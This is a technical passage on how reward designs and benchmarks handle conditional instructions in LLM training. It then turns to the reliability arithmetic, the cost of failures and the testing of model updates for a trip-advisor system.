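For parallel requirements, the reward is the average of their scores. In a sequence, each failure halves the value of the steps after it. One response in the paper failed to begin with the word "READY" but completed the next two steps, so it earned (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33 for the sequence. For a conditional structure, GPT-4.1 decides whether the condition holds, and only the applicable branch counts toward the reward.

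To see why this matters, take the rule "If the trip crosses a border, mention visa rules. Otherwise, suggest a train and give the journey time." A French traveller asks for a week in Vietnam, and the model writes three responses:

| Response | Requirements met, out of three | Reward if averaged over both branches | Reward for the active branch only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions visa rules | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
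| Suggests a train and gives the journey time | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Does all three | 3 | 1 | 1 |

When scores are averaged across branches, the response that takes the wrong branch scores twice as high as the correct one. The correct response also scores below the average of the three responses, so training would make it less likely. If only the active branch counts, the correct response scores higher than the wrong one, and training would make it more likely.

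The third response still gets full marks, although it recommends a train to Vietnam. LsrIF's reward doesn't depend on what the response does from the inactive branch, so it discourages over-application only when the branches conflict, as when one requires English and the other Chinese. The formula also assumes two branches, so it doesn't define a reward for when the condition is false and the rule has no "otherwise", which is the usual form of the visa rule.

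The reward depends on GPT-4.1 correctly deciding whether the condition holds. Ren and colleagues compared their small judge model with human annotators on 1,800 verdicts and found reasonable agreement, but they report no such check on GPT-4.1's decisions about the condition. Their formula decides whether the condition holds from the input alone, but one of their example instructions depends on whether the word "error" appears in the output.

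### Results with and without branch selection

The training data contains 10,574 conditional structures, about 27% of the total, alongside 17,510 parallel and 10,435 sequential ones. Ren and colleagues trained six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from a larger reasoning model, they also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

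| Training | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7 | 36.0 |
| Plain requirements, all averaged | 69.1 | 45.0 |
| Structured instructions, all averaged | 67.6 | 42.0 |
| LsrIF without branch selection | 67.9 | 44.0 |
| Full LsrIF | 71.5 | 47.0 |

Branch selection adds 3.6 points on IFEval, or about 19 of its 541 prompts. Training on structured instructions with an averaged reward did worse than training on plain requirements, as one would expect if averaging rewards the model for following the wrong branch. But training on plain requirements alone produced 7.4 of the 9.8 points gained. IFEval's requirements always apply, so a higher score isn't evidence that the model got better at checking conditions.

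AGENTIF is a better test because its conditional requirements come from real applications. Qwen3-8B's score rose only from 64.4% to 65.0%, and the distilled 7B model's fell 0.5 points. The other four models gained between 2.3 and 8.7 points.

We can infer little from these totals about whether the models improved on conditional requirements. If such requirements make up about 9% of what AGENTIF scores, as estimated earlier, Qwen3-8B's gain of 0.6 points could come from an improvement of nearly 7 points on them alone. The distilled 14B model gained 7.2 points. Conditional requirements could account for all of that only if its score on them rose by 80 points, so most of the gain must have come from other requirements.

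The only breakdown by structure covers ComplexBench instructions that combine branches with sequences. On those with two levels of nesting, the distilled 7B model rose from 42.7% to 44.3% and the 14B model from 64.1% to 68.7%. With three levels, the 7B model rose from 40.0% to 45.9% and the 14B model from 54.7% to 69.1%. That 14.4-point gain is the best evidence that LsrIF helps with branches, since the 14B model gained only 2.8 points on ComplexBench as a whole. However, Ren and colleagues don't report these scores for a model trained on plain requirements, so some of the gain may come from extra training of any kind.

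It would also help to know how often the first branch was the right one in training, since Wen and colleagues had to correct a similar imbalance in ComplexBench.

### What the attention analysis measures

Ren and colleagues suggest that LsrIF works by making models pay more attention to logical words. Their main evidence is *gradient saliency*, which estimates how much a small change to the model's internal representation of each prompt word would change the probability of the response. After training, in a handful of example prompts, saliency rose for connectors such as "First", "then" and "else", and for words that state requirements, such as "bullet" and "lowercase". Training also changed the parts of the network that control attention, by different amounts in different layers.

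Saliency can show which words the response is sensitive to, but not whether the model evaluated the condition correctly, because a model that takes the wrong branch could be just as sensitive to "else". It also doesn't show that the change in saliency caused the better scores. Training on unconditional requirements might also raise the saliency of "bullet" and "lowercase", and the examples don't include a comparison with a model trained that way.

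Thavarasa and Sukumar copied activations between prompts, which is more informative because it changes the model's internal result and tests whether the answer changes accordingly. They also got their result with labels closer to real policies, such as "block" and "allow". Running that test before and after LsrIF training, on cases the model originally got wrong, would show whether training improved the check.

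### Training on expert-written criteria

Besides the public ComplexConstraints benchmark, Surge AI had experts write 1,000 training prompts, each with 10 to 40 grading criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 of these prompts. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response met each criterion, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

The trained model met 73.4% of criteria on the held-out prompts, up from 57.9% before training. A Qwen3 model roughly 60 times its size scored about the same without this training. The share of tasks the trained model passed also rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, a benchmark Surge AI helped build, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations.

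This reward is a plain average, which LsrIF's example shows can go wrong. But the experts wrote the criteria for one prompt, so they could work out in advance which rules applied and include only those. If a £500 limit covers everyone except the boss, the criteria for a request about the boss's chair needn't mention the limit. Having an expert check the conditions is probably more reliable than using GPT-4.1, as LsrIF does, and certainly more expensive.

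Surge AI gives a single anecdote in which training seems to have reduced over-application. When asked to plan a restaurant's shifts, the original model wrote "NEED COVERAGE" for every shift, while the trained one wrote a full schedule and flagged only the shifts that nobody could fill. Conditional constraints are only one of several kinds in the prompts, and Mehta and colleagues don't report results for them separately, so the gains could have come from the other kinds. The gains also come from one training run, and Surge AI sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that such data works.

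### Rewarding the check itself

A reward for the final answer doesn't show whether the model failed at the condition or the action. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) built instructions from small steps, including yes-or-no conditions that code can verify. It first trained models on worked reasoning that goes through the steps in order, then used reinforcement learning with a judge that also scored the reasoning. Together, the two stages raised Qwen3-32B's score on ComplexBench from 82.0% to 85.2%. Worked reasoning alone raised it to 84.1% and reinforcement learning alone to 83.4%, so training on worked reasoning was enough to get most of the gain.

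*When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) presents StateIF, a method that comes closer to penalising over-application. It trains models on conversations in which users add, replace and withdraw instructions. The reward is the share of current instructions that the response follows, minus a penalty for following ones that have lapsed. Qwen3 models' average score across the benchmarks rose by 6.4 to 12.7 points, but at every model size the smallest gain was on ComplexBench.

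The penalty doesn't apply when the model follows a conditional instruction whose condition is false. StateIF calls such instructions "dormant" and counts them as neither current nor lapsed. Training still rewards the model for stating the status of each instruction in its reasoning, which should give it some practice at checking conditions.

Extending the penalty would be simple. In the Vietnam example, suppose the reward were the active branch's score minus half the share of the inactive branch that the response carried out. The correct response would still earn 1, a response that carried out both branches would earn 0.5, and one that carried out only the inactive branch would earn −0.5. The penalty should cover only actions that are wrong when the condition is false and that can be detected in the response. Yang excludes bans that no longer apply because obedience to them can't be reliably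 detected. For example, a response may lack "I" for reasons other than an old ban on the first person.

### Practice at leaving a rule alone

A penalty for over-application has an effect only if the training data includes inputs where the condition fails. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) describes a model that over-applied a correction after one-sided practice. The model had learned to leave out a value equal to the limit when counting items in a list, and every correction amounted to counting that value too. It then started counting the next value above the limit as well. After the corrections, 95 of 400 control answers were one too high, compared with 24 before. Equally one-sided corrections of another false belief did not have this effect.

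Safety training already uses both requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer. *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* (2025) keeps a training response to a harmful request only if it refuses, and a response to a harmless request only if it answers. Without the harmless requests, a model could do perfectly by refusing everything.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?*, applied the idea to conditional rules in general. Their model chooses from a list of actions instead of writing text. They trained it on pairs of situations that differ in one fact, which changes the correct action. For example, the model should release a payment if the request is within its deadline and refuse it otherwise. On new pairs, the share with both answers right rose from 30% to 98.7%. A version with the same amount of extra training on unrelated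 data scored 29%.

The improvement didn't clearly extend to real rules. On 36 short questions about insurance, policies and contracts, the model got 18 right both before and after training. A slower model that read the rule and each possible action together got 31. Replacing some of the artificial examples with real privacy policies didn't help either. Accuracy on one set of contract questions was 77.7% with the replacements, compared with 87.0% when training continued on artificial examples.

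Rajput and colleagues point out that their model may have learned which facts usually go with which action without reading the rule. To test for this, one has to keep the facts the same and change the rule. A set of four cases does both:

| Rule | Paris to Hanoi | Paris to Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Give the emergency number if the trip leaves France | Give it | Leave it out |
| Give the emergency number if the trip stays in France | Leave it out | Give it |

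A model that always gives the number gets two of the four right, and so does one that has learned to give it only for foreign trips. Only a model that uses both the rule and the trip gets all four right. A developer could train on many such sets and hold back some real rules, with inputs that meet their conditions and inputs that don't, to test whether the skill extends beyond the training examples.

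## What conditional failures do to reliability

A trip advisor with 20 conditional requirements, each relevant to 10% of requests, has to apply at least one of them on about 88% of requests. If it meets each requirement 80% of the time when it applies, about a third of its answers contain a failure. Yet each requirement scores 98% if it counts as met whenever it doesn't apply.

### How rare failures add up

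With *n* requirements, a relevance rate of *r* and a success rate of *s* on applicable inputs, a given requirement fails on *r*(1 − *s*) of all inputs. Here that is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. The share of inputs with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*(1 − *s*))^*n*

which is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%. The share of inputs on which at least one requirement applies is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%.

| Met when applicable | Score if inapplicable inputs count as met | Answers with at least one failure |
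|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 33% |
| 90% | 99% | 18% |
| 95% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 2% |

The scores in the middle column differ by less than two points, but the first advisor fails about 17 times as many customers as the last. Twenty conditional requirements is a lot for one prompt, and the tasks in Yang and colleagues' main experiment averaged eight. With eight requirements and the same rates, 15% of answers would contain a failure.

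### When failures come together

The formula assumes that requirements are independent, meaning that one condition holding does not make another more likely to hold, and one failure does not make another more likely. If either assumption is wrong, the average stays at 40 failures per 100 requests, but they may fall on fewer customers. The share of answers with at least one failure can range from 2%, if all 20 requirements fail on the same requests, to 40%, if no answer contains more than one failure.

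Conditions on real trips cluster. A trip abroad may call for advice on visas, currency, plug adapters, health insurance and phone charges all at once. If the 20 requirements form four such groups of five, and the conditions within a group always hold together, 24% of answers contain a failure instead of 33%. But a customer going abroad has a 67% chance of at least one failure from that group alone. If the cause is a failed condition check, such as mistaking the trip for a domestic one, all five requirements fail together. Only about 8% of answers then contain a failure, but each of those fails at least five requirements.

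Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured how often failures coincide. She gave 15 models up to 12 script-checkable requirements at a time. The correlation between two requirements averaged only 0.067, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always pass or fail together. The main exceptions were requirements that depended on the same feature of the output. A model that wrote the wrong number of sentences, for example, failed every requirement that involved the sentence count. Her requirements were all unconditional, but requirements that share a condition could fail together in the same way.

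Models that meet a similar share of individual requirements can differ greatly in how often they meet every requirement in a prompt. In the same study, Llama 3.1 405B met 46% of requirements and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42%, but Gemini met every requirement in 39% of prompts and Llama in only 12%. Gemini's failures were concentrated in fewer answers. This may be partly because it put its answer inside the required markers only 47% of the time, and failing to do so could spoil the whole answer.

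Dependence can be much stronger when a task has repeated steps. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of models playing a game succeeded 79% of the time when they had to make one cut. If cuts were independent, teams that had to make five would succeed 31% of the time. They actually succeeded 52% of the time, because a team that had worked out how to cooperate on the first cut could do the same on the rest. For a list of unrelated requirements, assuming independence is a reasonable first guess, though it probably overstates the share of answers with at least one failure.

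### Frequency and cost

In August 2025, a Spanish couple on their way to a concert in Puerto Rico couldn't board their flight. According to NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport*, one of them said in a video that she had asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa and the answer was no. They did need an ESTA, the online travel authorization for the United States.

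The answer was correct that Spanish citizens don't need a visa for Puerto Rico, as The Olive Press' *Don't trust ChatGPT* (2025) points out, but it omitted other entry rules. An LLM judge that only looked for a statement about visas would have passed this answer, which is a good reason to write the requirement as "visa or entry rules".

The story comes from the traveller's own account, and it concerns a general chatbot, not a trip advisor with a developer's system prompt. View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa*, a post on a travel blog, adds that the trip wasn't badly disrupted. OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) describes a worse case, in which a marketing strategist missed a conference after ChatGPT wrongly told him he needed no visa. These two cases illustrate the consequences a single error can have, but they can't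 show how often such errors happen.

To compare requirements, a developer can multiply the relevance rate, the miss rate and the average cost of a miss. Here are two requirements over 10,000 requests, with invented costs:

| | Mention entry rules | Ask about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The trip crosses a border | The user gives no preferences |
| Relevance rate | 5% | 40% |
| Missed when applicable | 10% | 20% |
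| Misses | 50 | 800 |
| Average cost of a miss | $100 | $1 |
| Total cost | $5,000 | $800 |

The $100 figure assumes that most travellers will learn about the entry rules some other way. If one in 20 doesn't, and being turned away costs that person $2,000, the average cost is $100. The advisor misses the entry rules far less often than it forgets to ask about preferences, but those misses do six times as much damage.

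The same costs also determine which way the advisor should err when it can't tell whether a trip crosses a border. If an unnecessary warning wastes 10 cents' worth of the reader's attention, the advisor should include a warning whenever the chance of a crossing is above about 0.1%. This no longer holds if warnings appear so often that travellers stop reading them.

Timing affects the cost too. IATA, the airlines' trade association, projects that the most expensive cases of denied boarding cost roughly $14,000 more than the cheapest. The difference depends mainly on how early staff find the problem and how well they handle it. An itinerary that mentions entry rules weeks before departure gives the traveller time to fix the problem at home.

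A requirement with severe consequences for failure therefore needs a higher pass mark as well as closer attention. If the agency will accept $500 in losses per 10,000 requests, the advisor can miss the entry rules on only 1% of foreign trips. To rule out a higher miss rate with 95% confidence, the agency would need to see the advisor get 299 foreign trips right in a row.

### When the model changes

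A prompt that meets a requirement today may fail it when the developer switches to a newer model. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B, then compared the scores for each requirement across versions. Most scores improved or barely changed, but 22.9% got worse.

When the prompt left out a requirement, the score for that requirement fell by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. In the additional health and lesson-planning tasks, 4.3% of unstated requirements got worse, compared with 2.3% of stated ones. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to newer models getting better at following instructions, which protects stated requirements, while their default behaviour changes in ways that help or hurt unstated ones.

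Even a minor model update could change how often outputs meet a requirement. Product descriptions from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o were 48% less likely to be easy to skim than those from the May 2024 version, and 14% less likely to mention customer support.

The study doesn't report these results separately for conditional requirements, and its scoring would hide many of their failures. It counts a requirement as met on inputs where it doesn't apply. The score for a requirement that applies to 10% of inputs can therefore fall by at most 10 points, even if the new model never meets it, so that requirement could never be among the 5.9%. The customer-support requirement applies only when the listing includes customer-support information. If half the listings did, and the 14% is in percentage points, the score on those listings fell by 28 points.

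Conditional requirements appear to be less stable, as their scores had a slightly wider spread, 1.7 points in the same study. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of model updates, but a new model or a new prompt can change default behavior, so conditional requirements may well be more likely to break in an update. Vacuous passes also make the spread look smaller than it is on applicable inputs.

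Newer models still lose some abilities as they gain others. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term *negative flip* for an input that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They looked for warning signs, such as low confidence, that would identify these inputs in small open models. Different signs worked for different tasks and updates, so a developer can't rely on any one of them instead of testing.

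The judge can change as well. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the prompt fixed and replaced the model that judged whether passages were relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. For one pairing of a prompt with a set of searches, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%. A developer who upgrades the trip advisor and its judge at the same time can't tell which upgrade caused a change in the score.

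Staying on an old model only works temporarily. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire versions within 12 to 18 months of general release and sometimes update hosted models without a changelog. In a small manual check, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the model, but a single failure could also be chance.

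### How many inputs a comparison needs

To detect a fall in reliability from 90% to 80% on applicable inputs, a developer needs about 200 of those inputs per version. This sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (the *power* of the test) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the *significance level*). If the condition holds for 5% of inputs, the developer needs to sample about 4,000 inputs per version to get 200 applicable ones.

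| Change on applicable inputs | Applicable inputs per version | Ordinary inputs at 5% relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 62 | 1,240 |
| 90% to 80% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 | 13,720 |
| 99% to 95% | 285 | 5,700 |

A developer who runs both versions on the same inputs may need fewer of them, because the results can be compared case by case. If the new version breaks 11.5% of cases and fixes 1.5%, about 100 inputs are enough to detect the net loss of 10 points. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the developer still needs about 200.

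Testing many requirements creates false alarms. With 20 independent tests at a 5% significance level, the chance of flagging at least one difference is 64% even if nothing has changed. Retesting each flagged requirement on fresh inputs removes most false alarms, but also misses about one in five real drops. When failures are as serious as they are for entry rules, it is safer to read the failed answers before dismissing an alarm.

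### A fixed test set or live traffic

With a fixed test set for each condition, the developer has to collect and label the 200 applicable inputs only once. The set also allows paired comparisons between versions and can reveal a drop in reliability before any customer sees the new version. But it can become outdated as customers change how they ask, and a prompt tuned on the same 200 requests may do worse on others.

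Live traffic shows what users currently ask and how often the requirement applies, but finding the requests it applies to takes work. If the requirement applies to 5% of requests, half of those selected by a 95% accurate classifier would be domestic trips, where it doesn't apply, so someone has to check the selections. Comparing last month's traffic with this month's also makes it hard to separate changes in the model from changes in the requests. For example, more families may ask about complicated trips in July.

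The bigger drawback is that live monitoring finds failures only after they have happened. An agency that receives 500 requests a day, 5% of them for foreign trips, needs eight days to collect 200 foreign-trip requests. If compliance has fallen to 80%, about 40 travellers will have received itineraries without entry rules by then.

It makes sense to use the fixed set to decide whether to switch models and live traffic to keep the set current:

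1. For each condition where a miss is costly, keep 200 applicable inputs and 100 inapplicable ones, including near misses. Do this for requirements the prompt leaves out as well as those it states.
2. Before switching, run the old and new versions on these inputs with the same prompt and the same judge. Compare missed applications and over-applications separately.
3. Read every case that the new version broke. Repeat the test on fresh inputs for any requirement that got significantly worse, and repair the prompt or keep the old version if the fall is real.
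4. Run about 60 applicable inputs per condition every week to catch silent changes. This will usually detect a fall from 90% to 70%, but not a smaller one.
5. Each month, label 300 random live requests to update the relevance rates, and add any unfamiliar kinds of applicable request to the test set.

If a requirement matters less, 60 applicable inputs per version may be enough for the main comparison too.

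### What a developer can claim after testing

After testing, a developer can state the compliance rate for each condition, with its margin. If the advisor included the entry rules on 180 of 200 foreign trips, a fair claim would be:

> On 200 requests for foreign trips, collected in November, this version included the entry rules 90% of the time (95% interval: 85–93%). Foreign trips made up 5% of 1,000 random requests (4–7%).

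Those intervals use Wilson's formula, which both *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommend for small pass-or-fail tests. The simpler formula gives a margin of zero when a model gets everything right. Wilson's gives 98–100% for 200 out of 200, so even a perfect result doesn't show that the advisor never forgets.

How widely the claim applies depends on how the inputs were chosen. NIST, the US standards body, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov explains that benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a wider population of similar questions. A developer can use a random sample of the agency's foreign trips to estimate accuracy on its other foreign trips, but can't do the same with a set they have filled with near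 misses.

An average over all requirements can't replace these separate figures. The advisor with 20 requirements averages 98% if inapplicable inputs count as met, and 80% if they are excluded. Readers can't tell from either average whether the advisor leaves out visas or birthday greetings, or that a third of its customers get an incomplete answer.

The developer can measure that last figure directly by checking the answers to 300 random requests against every requirement that applies to each. If 200 answers have no failures, the share is 67%, with an interval of 61–72%. This estimate doesn't depend on the independence assumption, because the sample already reflects any clustering of conditions or failures.
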